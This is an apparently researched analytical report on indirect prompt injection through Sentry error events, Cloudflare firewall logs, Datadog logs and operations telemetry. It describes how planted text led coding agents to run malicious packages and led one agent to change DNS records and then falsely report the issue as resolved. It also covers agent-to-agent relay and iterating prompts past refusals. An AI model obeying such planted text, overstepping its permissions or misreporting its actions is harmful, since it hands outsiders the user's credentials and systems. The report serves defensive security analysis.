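# When AI agents read data that anyone can write: telemetry, logs, forms and issue trackers

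## Stores that outsiders write to and only the owner reads

Organisations that run software collect large amounts of text they did not write. An error tracker gathers crash reports from every copy of an app, a web server logs the requests it receives, an enquiry form fills a sales database, and an open-source project takes bug reports from anyone. For a long time, only the owner's staff used these records, with help from some fairly simple programs. Companies now let AI agents read them too. An agent here is a language model that can call tools, for example to read records, run commands or send data. If a stranger's text changes what the agent does, the agent acts with the permissions its owner gave it. Security researchers published several working demonstrations of this in 2025 and 2026.

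Each of these stores has an unauthenticated write channel, a route by which people the owner has not vetted can add text to a store they cannot read. Public issue trackers fit the definition loosely. Anyone can read them, but only the maintainers were able to act on a report.

### Why the stores accept text from strangers

Many of these records are telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and traces that software records about its own operation. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a security study of AI agents in IT operations by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes logs as records of single events, such as errors; metrics as measurements over time, such as processor use; and traces as records of one request's path through several services. Monitoring tools collect all three, make them searchable, and raise alerts when something looks wrong.

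Code in a web page can't keep a secret that proves where a record came from, as software on a company's own servers can, because the browser downloads the code and any user can read it. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, a best-practice document by Parecki, De Ryck and Waite from August 2026, calls such code "unfit to contain provisioned secrets". Because a secret shipped to many users is no longer confidential, the document forbids login servers from accepting one as proof of an application's identity.

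Requiring users to log in first would not help much, because some of the failures an owner most needs to hear about happen before anyone can log in. W3C's *Reporting API* (2025), a draft standard for error reports that browsers send automatically, covers conditions that stop a site from loading at all. When a report goes to a different site from the page that produced it, as is usual with an outside monitoring service, the browser omits credentials to protect the user's privacy. Credentials could give the service information about the user that it could not otherwise get.

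Companies and software projects use forms and issue trackers to hear from people they don't know. Salesforce's *HOW TO* page on lead generation describes a web form that can create up to 500 new leads (records of possible customers) a day in a company's sales database, with spam filtering. A company that vetted people before they could enquire would lose some of the customers it built the form to find. A software project that vetted people before they could report bugs would similarly lose some reports, because the person who hits an obscure bug is often someone the maintainers have never heard of.

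### Three routes in

The most direct way for an outsider to write to such a store is to send it records, either with no key, as on a web form, or with a write-only key, a public identifier that lets its holder submit records but not read them. Sentry, a widely used error tracker, calls its version a Data Source Name, or DSN. In its documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)*, Sentry says these keys are safe to publish because they can be used only to submit new events, not to read data. It acknowledges that any user can send events "with any information they want", but says such abuse is rare and that customers can block the sender's network address or replace the key. In the support article *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability*, Sentry says it is not.

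Other vendors reason the same way. Datadog's *API and Application Keys* explains that the company's ordinary keys would be exposed inside a browser, mobile or TV app, so those apps use a "client token" instead. In its guidance on monitoring real users' browsers, Datadog says a visible token creates no risk of data loss, but recommends rotating tokens regularly to guard against other misuse. Mackerel, a smaller monitoring service, limits its client tokens to posting traces and lets customers cap each token's sending rate. Last9 restricts its tokens to websites the customer has listed, and describes write-only tokens as the industry standard for browser monitoring.

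All of these assurances are about confidentiality, and they are correct that someone who copies the key learns nothing about the owner's data. They don't cover what the submitted text might do to the person or AI agent that reads it.

An outsider can also get text into a store without contacting it. In an indirect write, the owner's system copies text from an outsider's request into a log or alert. A web server typically logs the address a visitor requested and the text identifying the visitor's browser, and the visitor controls both. A login service records the user name someone tried, even when the attempt fails. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, an article by a consultant at a security services firm, points to both kinds of record as places where people with no account can influence what a log contains. Because the owner's server is authorized to write to the log, a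 check on who may submit records would not block these.

The remaining route is a free account. A public issue tracker or support forum may require people to sign in before they post, so each record carries a name. But if anyone can open an account in a few minutes, the owner learns very little from the name about the person who posted.

### What could go wrong before agents

Owners knew that strangers could write to these stores, and mostly regarded it as a nuisance. In *DSN private/public*, a thread on Sentry's forum, one person replied that unwanted events were the worst that could happen and that all analytics services share the problem. In another thread, *How does Sentry prevent spammers?*, someone conceded that nothing can prevent such spam automatically, but said that "we" had not heard of it causing a practical issue, and that genuine crash reports with no useful information were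 a bigger annoyance. A flood of events could also cost the owner money if the service charged by volume, and false records could distort the owner's statistics.

The more serious harms came from flaws in the software that stored or displayed the text. OWASP's *Log Injection*, a reference page from a non-profit that works on web security, describes an application that expects a number, receives something else, and copies it into an error message in the log. If the input contains line breaks, the sender can add what looks like a separate, genuine entry. Forged entries can hide an intrusion or implicate someone else. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes the fault to the program that writes the log, because that program fails to neutralise special characters in outside input.

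Stored cross-site scripting attacks the person who views the stored data. An outsider submits text containing a script, and the store keeps it. When a staff member later opens the record in a web dashboard, the browser runs the script as part of the page. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, the standard under which browsers report blocked content to a site's owner, warns developers to treat those reports as "attacker-controlled data". It advises escaping the content before displaying it, which means converting special characters so that the browser shows them as plain text.

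The most damaging precedent is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library that developers had built into thousands of other software packages. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the project's volunteers accepted a feature in July 2013 that let the library look up outside data while it handled a log message. If an outsider controlled part of the message, the lookup could fetch code from a server the outsider chose and run it. Getting the right text logged could therefore be enough to take over a machine. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. US government analysts gave it a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it, and one US cabinet department reported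 spending 33,000 hours on its response. The Board found that exploitation had generally stayed below what many experts predicted, though it had no authoritative data.

Text in a log could trigger actions well before anyone connected a language model to one, as Log4Shell shows. That flaw had a clean fix. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021) records that Log4j's developers turned the lookup behaviour off by default in version 2.15.0 and removed it in 2.16.0. Programs kept logging whatever strangers sent, but the library no longer treated any of it as a command to fetch code.

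Security catalogues had even listed automated readers as possible targets. MITRE's entry on tampering with web server logs, reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-117 Detail*, warns that attackers may aim malicious text at jobs, filters, reports and "other agents that process the logs". "Agents" here means any programs that process a log. Such a program can generally do only a fixed set of things with an entry, and an attacker needs a bug to make it do anything else.

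### What a human reader supplied

When the reader was a person, two further safeguards applied, although nobody had designed them as security controls. The first was doubt. In a Sentry forum thread titled *Getting server errors from a server I don't own*, a developer who received a run of error reports from someone else's machine wonders whether the key has leaked, whether the sender could have faked the web address in the report, and whether an old network address might once have belonged to someone else. *Mitigate XSS Attacks with Content Security Policy* explains that the maintainers of the forum software Discourse turned browser reports off by default because most of the ones they received were false alarms, many apparently caused by browser extensions.

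The second safeguard was that a person had to decide separately to act on what they read. An engineer who wants to follow an error report's suggestion has to open another program and type a command or edit a file, and can reconsider before doing so. Neither safeguard is dependable, since people often paste commands from strangers, but an attacker had to get past both for each reader.

### Agents, tool output and one stream of text

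An agent can go from reading to acting within a single task. Pasquini and colleagues describe an operations agent that is activated by an alert, queries the stored telemetry over several rounds, and submits a diagnosis with a proposed fix. In some deployments a human engineer then decides whether to apply the fix. In fully autonomous ones the software applies it, for instance through a command line on the affected machine. Similarly, a coding agent given a bug to fix will commonly read the matching error report as background, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Platform Fix Is Coming* describes. It runs on the developer's computer with the developer's own access.

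Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers the agent a list of tools, one of which might fetch recent errors from a tracker. When the model requests a tool, the server runs it and returns the result, known as tool output, which is added to the model's input.

When an agent reads such a record, it is hard to keep instructions separate from data. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the tool output. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give instructions in tool output less weight or none. That training produces a tendency, which can fail, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces it. LevelBlue compares the problem to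 SQL injection, in which text typed into a form changes the database query it is inserted into. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the values to the database separately. Language models have no equally firm separation, and an agent diagnosing a fault has to interpret the record to be useful.

Indirect prompt injection means steering a model through text in the data it reads rather than through its user's request. Planted text is text that an outsider puts in the store, hoping an agent will act on it. Older defences do little against it. Escaping stops a browser from running a script but leaves an ordinary English sentence unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues point out that rules enforcing a strict log format don't stop their attack either, because it breaks no format.

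The harm depends on what else the agent can do. The LevelBlue consultant planted text in a web server log, a remote-login log and a Windows record of a failed login, then asked a different, unnamed model to summarise each one. In the published examples, all three models reported a false source address. The article gives no count of trials, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. These models were only writing summaries, so the immediate damage was a misinformed analyst, but that can still matter a good deal if the analyst investigates the wrong machine.

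For their own attack, Pasquini and colleagues require a target that uses AI for its IT operations, has a public interface, and stores at least one record containing something that came in through that interface. Those requirements are specific to IT operations and take the agent's power to propose or apply a fix for granted. A test that also fits sales forms and issue trackers has to state that power separately:

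1. Outsiders can write to the store.
2. An agent reads it.
3. The same agent can act or send data out.

The summarising models in the LevelBlue examples met the first two conditions. A coding agent that reads public crash reports and can run commands on a developer's computer meets all three.

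## Error reports: the Sentry disclosure of June 2026

*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, published on 9 June 2026 by Tenet Security, a company that specialises in securing AI agents, describes an attack on coding agents and names it Agentjacking. An outsider sends Sentry a false error report, a developer asks an agent to deal with open errors, and the agent runs the outsider's code on the developer's machine.

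### How an error gets from an app to an agent

Sentry records crashes and other failures in its customers' software and groups them into issues for developers to work through. The company says more than 4 million developers and 140,000 organisations use it.

A developer installs Sentry's library in an app and gives it the project's DSN, which contains a server address, a project number and a public key. When the app fails, the library sends a record of the failure, called an event, to that address. A DSN can also contain a secret, but Sentry calls that part "effectively deprecated" and plans to ignore it in future versions. One participant in the forum thread *DSN private/public* wrote that advising customers to hide DSNs elsewhere would send a mixed message, because they are already public in browser code. Another accepted that some DSNs have to be public but thought it was still worth some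 effort to keep the rest private.

Agents read Sentry events through an MCP server that Sentry hosts. A developer has to log in and approve a set of permissions before an agent can use it, so Sentry knows who is reading an event, but not who wrote it. Sentry's documentation for the server lists more than 16 tools, including ones that search for errors and examine a single issue, and suggests requests such as asking the agent to diagnose a particular issue and propose solutions. Sentry also has a tutorial on doing this with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the tutorial, Sentry reports the error, the MCP server supplies the context, and Cursor writes the fix. The developer in Tenet's attack uses an agent in the same ordinary way.

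Snyk (2026), a firm that checks software for weaknesses, flagged the risk before Tenet did. Its automated audit of a Sentry add-on for agents on 13 March rated the add-on a medium risk. The add-on's tools fetched issue text that outsiders could have written, and the agent used that text to decide what to do next.

Sentry's *Security*, a developer document about its MCP server, predates the disclosure and has a section on prompt injection. The measures in that section check what goes into the tools, for example whether a web address belongs to Sentry, but none of them covers the event text that the agent receives. The section also states that the tools don't execute commands that users provide. That is a reasonable promise about Sentry's server, but the coding agent connected to it can execute commands.

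Users had little other warning. *Sentry*, Anthropic's page for adding the Sentry connector to its Claude assistant, advises people to use only connectors from developers they trust. A user could follow that advice, reasonably decide that Sentry is trustworthy, and still not know who wrote a given event.

### From a false event to a command

The Hacker News (2026) describes Tenet's attack chain. An outsider takes the target's DSN from its public website and uses it to submit a fake error. The error text includes a supposed fix, formatted to look like guidance from Sentry. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved issues, the agent retrieves them through the MCP server, including the fake one, and runs the command it contains.

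In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded and ran a package that Tenet had placed in a public software registry, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. Because the agent works under the developer's account, the package could do anything the developer could. Developers' machines often hold keys to cloud services and code repositories, and a hostile package could send these to an attacker, who might use them to get into the systems that build and release the company's software.

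The outsider can't control whether or when a developer will make the request. But sending an event takes almost no effort, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that an outsider could send the same planted text to thousands of projects at once.

An event record looks the same to a developer and an agent, so Tenet Security gives developers too much credit when it argues that they can verify whether a real crash produced the event and an agent cannot. A developer can check whether the code contains the function that supposedly failed, and might wonder why an error tracker is recommending an unfamiliar package. A coding agent usually has the same source code open and could make the same checks. The tests show that agents often ran the command anyway, which is a problem for anyone who relies on one but doesn't establish that agents cannot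 verify events.

### What the figures count

Tenet's headline figures are 2,388 organisations, more than 100 agents and an 85% success rate. These figures measure different things, and press accounts disagree about two of them.

Tenet found usable DSNs for 2,388 organisations. Vaughan (2026) says in *Agentjacking*, an article about defending OpenAI's Codex coding agent, that Tenet did this by passive reconnaissance, which normally means using information that is already public. Only 71 of the organisations rank among the top million websites on Tranco, a popularity list, and the total is less than 2% of the 140,000 organisations that Sentry says use it. The number of public DSNs is probably much larger, because any website that uses Sentry to collect browser errors has to publish one. But an organisation on Tenet's list may not have connected an agent to Sentry, in which case this attack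 would not affect it. The figure therefore shows how easily an outsider can find somewhere to write, but it is a poor measure of how many developers the outsider could reach.

The second figure comes closer to measuring harm. Tenet Security reports that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors. Hackread and TechSpective (2026), the latter in its introduction to an interview with Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, instead report more than 100 organisations, which is a different claim because one company can run many agents. The Hacker News says that Tenet tested the attack against more than 100 organisations, which would make the figure a count of targets, some of which may have resisted. Tenet's own wording supports the count of agents.

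The accounts also differ on which products the 85% covers. Infosecurity Magazine and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* apply it to Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code combined. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies it to Claude Code alone. Callahan's article deserves less weight because it appeared on a news site that seems to publish machine-written reports, but it quotes Tenet at length and might include a detail that the others left out.

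None of these accounts gives the number of trials, so the percentage is hard to use. If Tenet ran 20 trials and 17 succeeded, a 95% confidence interval would be about 62% to 97%, whereas 170 successes in 200 trials would narrow it to about 79% to 90%. A pooled figure for three products could also hide large differences between them.

It's also unclear what counted as a trial. A planted event has no effect if nobody asks an agent to look at it, so the 85% is probably the share of cases in which an agent read the planted text and then ran the command. The chance that a given false report leads to a compromise would be lower, perhaps far lower, and depend on how often developers have agents go through their error queues.

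Some of the failures may have come from agents that asked for confirmation before running the command. If so, the 85% partly reflects how the agents were set up. Coding agents commonly let developers choose between approving each command and letting some or all of them run automatically. The figure might have been much lower if every command had required approval, or similar if the developers habitually clicked yes.

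### Tests inside real organisations

In much of the testing, which Tenet calls controlled, its code ran inside working organisations. These included a technology company in the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest US companies by revenue) worth about $250 billion. The Next Web adds that a cloud-security vendor was among those exposed. Hackread describes successful tests on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines, which build and test software with no developer at the keyboard.

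VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports Tenet's claim that it limited the risk by attaching disclosure headers, which label the activity as research, and by collecting only a restricted set of metadata and no secrets. The article doesn't say whether the organisations had agreed to the tests. People who know about a test may set up their agents to suit it, so the results are better evidence about ordinary working conditions if the organisations didn't know. But in that case, Tenet was running its code on strangers' machines without asking them.

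The tests show that the whole chain works outside a demonstration, on several products and at companies that presumably take security seriously. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it is unclear whether criminals have used it.

### Why warnings and security tools didn't stop it

Tenet tried an obvious defence, telling agents not to obey text they find in error reports. In a passage that Callahan quotes, the company says that agents ran the command even when detailed system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and skills (reusable instruction files) told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet concluded that a better prompt cannot fix the problem.

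The result fits the previous section's point that training makes a model tend to discount instructions in tool output but doesn't reliably stop it from following them. It doesn't show whether the warnings helped at all, because none of the accounts compares attack success rates with and without them. If a warning cut the rate from 85% to 40%, Tenet's statement would still be true, and a company might still want to use the warning. CPO Magazine says agents always followed the planted text despite such warnings, which goes further than the published evidence and is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 85%.

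Conventional security products also missed the attack, largely because of the route it took. The attacker sends the false event to Sentry's servers, bypassing the victim's firewall. The agent then fetches the event over a connection the developer has approved, using the developer's login, and runs a command that downloads a package from a public registry. Developers do this routinely, so intrusion-detection software on the computer would register a familiar program performing a normal task under the right account. Tenet calls this an "Authorized Intent Chain" because nobody in the sequence exceeds their permissions.

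Tenet's stronger claim, quoted by The Hacker News, is that the attack gets past these products "because there is nothing malicious to detect". This holds for the steps up to the download. It is less convincing for the later steps of a real attack, when an unfamiliar package would read credential files and send them to an unfamiliar server. Some security products look for that behaviour regardless of who started the program. Tenet deliberately restrained its package, so these products had less to detect than they would in a real theft. VPNCentral advises companies to monitor package installations and outgoing traffic from developers' machines, which would make little sense if the attack produced nothing to detect.

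Tenet specialises in security for agents, so it also has a commercial interest in this argument. It concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is "at the agent's runtime", meaning while the agent is working and about to act. The conclusion may still be right, but Tenet's interest is a reason to want the trial counts and to have someone else repeat the tests against a range of existing products.

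### Sentry's response, and how far it holds

Tenet reported its findings to Sentry on 3 June, six days before it published them. By Tenet's account, Sentry's leadership acknowledged them the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry did turn on a service-wide filter that blocks one specific string, which Hackread identifies as the text from Tenet's test. VPNCentral reports that Sentry left the fix to the companies that make the models.

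All of this comes from Tenet or from journalists reporting what Tenet said. Sentry doesn't appear to have published a statement, so the context of those three words is unknown. In October 2026, its public documentation still described DSNs as safe to publish and abuse of them as rare.

The filter would stop someone who copied Tenet's test exactly. It offers almost no protection against anyone else, because an attacker can word the same request in many other ways. The Next Web says the filter treats the symptom, which seems fair.

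Sentry's refusal to attempt a deeper fix is easier to defend, at least for the part of its service that receives events. A browser that reports a real crash and a stranger who invents one can send the same data with the same public key. Rejecting events that contain anything resembling a command would also block real error messages, which often contain commands that developers need to see.

However, Sentry also built the MCP server. It can't stop strangers from submitting text, but it can decide how the server presents that text to an agent and how clearly to separate it from Sentry's own words. Tenet's planted text worked partly because it looked the same as Sentry's own guidance once the server had returned it.

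Other companies have done some of this with their own servers. MongoDB's *[Security] Missing untrusted data wrapper*, a ticket in the database company's issue tracker, records that several of its MCP tools returned text to the model without a wrapper marking it as untrusted. The team considered the fix simple and completed it. Redpanda, a data-streaming company with its own Sentry connector, removes the parts of an event that describe the user and the request before an agent sees the event. It passes on the tags unchanged but warns that they can contain values supplied by users.

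Neither measure would have reliably stopped Tenet. A wrapper works only if the model heeds its label, and Tenet found agents that ignored more detailed warnings. Removing fields helps only if the planted text is in one of them, and the error message has to stay because an agent can't diagnose the error without it. Still, "not defensible" is too sweeping if it covers the MCP server as well as the receiving end, because Sentry could have made the attack harder at the server, even if it couldn't have prevented it. The accounts from June and August don't describe any such change.

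Sentry and Tenet Security disagree mostly about who should act. They are closer on the cause than The Next Web suggests when it describes a standoff in which nobody wants to take responsibility for the fix. Tenet itself calls the flaw a limitation of the models and says that nobody can patch it away as a misconfiguration. In another passage that Callahan quotes, Tenet places the weakness in how agents handle tool output and says no single product is at fault. Sentry looks to the model makers, who can train models to resist planted text better but haven't been able to guarantee it. Tenet wants a separate control that inspects what the agent is about to do, which wouldn't depend on the model resisting the planted text.

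VPNCentral notes that Sentry's code repository describes the MCP server as designed for "human-in-the-loop" coding agents, which work with a person supervising them. On that view, a developer who lets an agent run commands unchecked has removed a safeguard that Sentry was counting on. But Sentry's tutorial promotes a shorter debugging loop, and checking every command uses up some of the time saved. Because much of the product's appeal is that it needs less supervision, Sentry can't rely very heavily on supervision as a safeguard.

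### Seer passes the text on

Tenet presented another attack through Sentry in August 2026 at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in a talk that also covered attacks through Cloudflare and Datadog. This time the planted text went through two agents. The first was Seer, Sentry's AI agent, which analyses errors and suggests causes and fixes. Sentry encourages developers to call Seer through the MCP server for complicated bugs, so a coding agent can call it in the middle of a task.

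SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Seer read the false error and returned to Cursor an analysis that included the planted fix as Seer's own finding. Cursor acted on the analysis and ran the malicious package. Tenet calls this "agent-to-agent lateral movement", borrowing the term for an intruder moving from one machine to another inside a network. SC Media gives no success rate or number of trials for this version, so its report shows that the relay can happen but not how often.

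In the June attack, Cursor read the event directly, so the planted text was inside an error record, and a cautious agent or a wrapper could have treated everything in that record as suspect. When Seer rewrites the text first, Cursor receives it as an expert opinion that really does come from Sentry's own system. A label on the original event would protect Cursor only if Seer's answer carried the label too. Seer's access to the customer's code makes its analysis more persuasive still. Sentry recommends connecting code repositories so that Seer can look for causes in the code as well as in the error report.

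The test at the end of the previous section, whether the agent that reads the store can also act, therefore needs a small change. This attack works without Seer running any commands, because Cursor runs them. An agent that can only read and summarise is still dangerous if another agent acts on its summaries.

Sentry also has a weaker case for leaving this problem to others, because Seer is its own product and Sentry decides what Seer reads and how it presents its conclusions. In June Sentry could say that it only delivered the text and that another company's agent followed it. SC Media reports no specific change to Seer, only Tenet's general statement that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk. By then Tenet was describing the pattern across Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog as "a design reality" that the platforms acknowledge they can't fix at their end.

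## Firewall and application logs: the Cloudflare and Datadog demonstrations of August 2026

Tenet used the name GhostJacking for the Seer relay and the other two attacks in its DEF CON talk. The attack through Cloudflare didn't even require a public key.

### A blocked request that led to a hijacked domain

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors and carries about 20% of all web traffic, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. Its web application firewall checks incoming requests and blocks those that look like attacks. Many customers also use Cloudflare to manage their DNS records, the public entries that tell browsers and mail servers which machines handle a company's domain.

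In Tenet's demonstration, an outsider sent a website a request containing planted text. The firewall correctly blocked the request and recorded it word for word. A user then asked an agent to review the blocked events. SC Media reports that the planted text imitated the output of a security scanner and described a supposed problem with the domain's DNS settings. In response, the agent changed one DNS record and added another, which would let an attacker redirect the company's web and email traffic. According to SecurityWeek, the agent then reported the issue as resolved.

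This is an indirect write. The outsider had no key or account and sent nothing directly to the log. Cloudflare's firewall wrote the entry, so checking who submitted it wouldn't have helped. The outsider wanted the firewall to block the request because, in Tenet's words, "that block is what carries the attack in", so a stricter firewall wouldn't have helped either.

Keeping the text is useful because firewalls sometimes block genuine customers, and an analyst who can't see what a request contained will struggle to tell a false alarm from an attack.

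The agent had one connection for reading the logs and another for changing settings at Cloudflare. It didn't need to run any code on the user's computer, so watching developers' machines for unfamiliar packages, which was sensible advice after the June attack, would not have helped. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), an article from a security advisory firm, quotes the claim in Tenet's report that "nothing ever trips an alarm". This claim is more convincing than Tenet's similar one in June, because the harmful step was a single routine change made with valid credentials. But a company could still alert staff to every DNS change, and most companies change these records rarely enough that someone might check the alert.

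Jeff Brown, an IANS adviser, warns that when an agent uses an employee's credentials, a company may be unable to establish who is responsible for the agent's actions. The records would show a change by the employee, even though the employee had only asked the agent to review blocked requests.

### From a public token to an engineer's credentials

The Datadog attack is closer to the June attack on Sentry. Tenet took one of the client tokens that Datadog's customers leave in public view and used it to submit a false log entry that looked like an urgent diagnostic alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, to check for errors, the agent read the entry and ran a command that installed a malicious package. Antipov (2026) says in *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл*, a Russian news report, that in the laboratory this gave Tenet access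 to environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys) and to credentials for cloud services.

SC Media describes the tokens Tenet found as leaked, which is misleading for any that were in web pages, because Datadog instructs customers to put them there. Replacing such a token would achieve little, because the new one would be just as visible.

The token gained no new permissions, and Datadog's assurance that a visible token creates no risk of data loss was reasonable when only people and dashboards read the logs. But when an agent that reads them can also reach secrets and send data out, someone with only the write-only token can obtain those secrets, because the agent collects and sends them. The harm the token can do therefore depends on what every reader of the log can do, which Datadog doesn't control and the web developer who published the token may not know.

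Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that attackers could also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools, so deleting the false entry wouldn't necessarily remove them.

### Success rates and counts of exposure

Tenet's headline success rate, about nine in ten, is for the Cloudflare attack against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The live demonstration used a different agent, Cursor, according to Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026), a French summary of a VentureBeat article. None of the coverage gives a success rate for Cursor or for the Datadog attack.

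If "9 times out of 10" means exactly ten trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to just under 100%. Even 55% would be far too high for an agent that can redirect a company's email. Tenet also says that in a controlled lab test it used one AI session to revise the planted text in response to another session's refusals until the attack worked. Its results may therefore be a better guide to a persistent attacker's chances than to the chances of a first attempt succeeding. PointGuard AI, which also sells agent security, cautions in *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* against applying the rate to every model or deployment. A different test of the same model gave a contrasting result.

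Tenet also estimated how many organisations might be open to these attacks. SC Media reports that at least 48 organisations, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500, use a "potentially susceptible" Cloudflare set-up. Infosecurity Magazine says they include a trillion-dollar technology company, a global payments provider and a leading AI research lab. According to Antipov, Tenet identified the 48 from 73 public items and extrapolated to more than 15,000 organisations. That is more than 300 times the original count, and none of the coverage explains how Tenet extrapolated. Public material might well show that a company has connected an agent to Cloudflare, but it seems less likely to show whether the agent can edit DNS records, which this attack requires.

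Infosecurity Magazine's opening claim, that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, is much weaker. It seems to come from the share of those companies that use each platform, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog, but a company can use either service without giving an AI agent access to it.

The Datadog figure of more than 2,700 is a number of tokens, and one organisation may have several. Antipov gives 2,700 as the number of organisations with signs of the vulnerable Cloudflare configuration, probably by mistake, because SC Media, SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine and IANS all report it as the number of Datadog keys. Like the June count of Sentry keys, the Datadog figure doesn't show how many of the organisations' logs an agent reads.

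Nobody has reported a real attack of either kind. PointGuard AI says that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests and that nobody has confirmed that working systems were exploited. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) is therefore wrong to call the Cloudflare attack "a live pattern with names attached". The coverage doesn't name the 48 organisations, and their risky set-ups don't mean that they were attacked.

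### What the platforms have said

Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. According to Antipov, it reported them to Datadog on 17 June, more than seven weeks before the talk. Neither Cloudflare nor Datadog appears to have published a reply. Only Tenet says that the platforms "acknowledge" they can't fix the problem at their end, and Tenet sells the kind of control that would then be needed.

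Tenet also says that everyone fixed what was fixable before the talk, but the coverage doesn't identify any change at Cloudflare or Datadog. The only specific fix it describes is Anthropic's, for a separate flaw in the Claude Desktop app. Tenet found a way around the app's sandbox, which should stop the assistant from sending data to arbitrary servers. Anthropic could fix this because the sandbox wasn't working as intended, whereas the firewall and the log in the Cloudflare attack both were.

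In an October post, Cloudflare (2026) described the agents that analyse alerts for its managed security service. The design is more cautious than the one in the demonstration, though the post isn't a response to Tenet. Ordinary code collects the evidence, models analyse it, and human analysts receive the recommendations. Planted text could still distort a recommendation, much as it misled the summarising models in LevelBlue's examples, but an analyst would have a chance to reject the recommendation.

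### Could the platforms close the problem?

Tenet is right that the platforms can't keep the text out. Cloudflare can't stop strangers from sending requests to a public website, and Datadog, like Sentry, has trouble telling real browser errors from fake ones.

Both companies could still change what an agent receives. Cloudflare's tools could return only the time, the source address and the rule that blocked each request, unless the user asked for the full text. That would be enough for many routine reviews. Datadog presumably knows which entries arrived with a client token, so it could leave them out when an engineer asks about faults on the company's own servers. These changes would reduce an outsider's opportunities but not eliminate them, because an agent investigating a browser error has to read what the browser sent.

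Tenet's claim is least convincing for the final step, which Cloudflare controls. Cloudflare runs the DNS service, and the agent made its change through a Cloudflare tool. Cloudflare could require a person to approve such changes somewhere the agent can't reach.

Steve Wilson, who leads AI and product at the security company Exabeam, has proposed such a gate. In Le Fil IA's account, an agent could propose a specific DNS change but never authorise it. A fixed policy check outside the model would allow changes the company had defined as safe and send ambiguous or high-impact ones to a named person. Companies could build this themselves, but Cloudflare could do it once for all its customers.

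A gate would cause some inconvenience, since companies also use scripts to change DNS records and Cloudflare would have to avoid delaying them. It could also fail if the person approving the change trusted the agent's claim that it would fix a security problem. Showing that person where the traffic would go, rather than the agent's summary, would make the deception easier to spot.

Cloudflare's share of the responsibility also depends on what it had recommended. Infosecurity Magazine says Tenet tested the attack on Cloudflare's recommended set-up. SecurityWeek's account suggests that this means the firewall settings, whereas Antipov says it means the configuration of Claude Code. If Cloudflare advised customers to give one agent both the blocked requests and permission to edit DNS, it could have reduced the risk considerably by changing its advice. If the recommendation covered only the firewall,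 the customer chose to give the agent that permission.

Datadog has much less control over the final step, because the command ran outside its service, with the engineer's access. The engineer's company or the maker of the coding agent has to provide protection there. Tenet has released a free tool for Cursor and Claude Code, agent-jackstop, which blocks outgoing network connections by default and requires a person to approve any command. Tenet says that blocking these connections alone is enough to stop the attacker's download and the data leak.

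That seems right for the Datadog attack, but it wouldn't stop the Cloudflare one if the company had already allowed the agent to connect to Cloudflare. IANS advises that agents that read logs should be read-only and have no access to DNS, which would cover that case too.

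## Telemetry read by automated operations agents: an attack and a defence tested together

IANS's advice to make log-reading agents read-only is hard to follow when an agent's job is to repair the system it reads about. Operations agents work out why running software has failed, then fix it or tell an engineer how to. Pasquini and colleagues posted their study of these agents in August 2025 and published it at the academic conference USENIX Security in 2026. They built an attack, measured how often it worked, then tested a defence on the same systems. Unlike Tenet, they published the number of trials and a result for every setting, so readers can check their figures.

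### Agents that repair running systems

When a large website fails, on-call engineers usually search the telemetry for the cause. In the podcast interview *Attack of the automated ops* (CyberWire, 2025), Pasquini describes agents that take over this work. He says they have administrator-level rights, so they can install software or change how a network routes traffic, and that agents in other uses have far less power.

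An alert, a user's ticket or a fixed schedule can start such an agent. It can query the telemetry and run commands to inspect the system before it proposes a remedy.

The outsider in the study can use only the target's public website or programming interface. They don't know which model or agent the company uses, which inputs end up in its telemetry, or whether a person approves the agent's fixes. In the main tests, the company hasn't prepared for this kind of attack.

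The outsider writes to the error records indirectly, by putting planted text in requests that are likely to fail. This works because applications tend to log failures along with what the user sent. The logging is working correctly. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating intruders with decoy storage, points out that a cloud provider should record such text faithfully.

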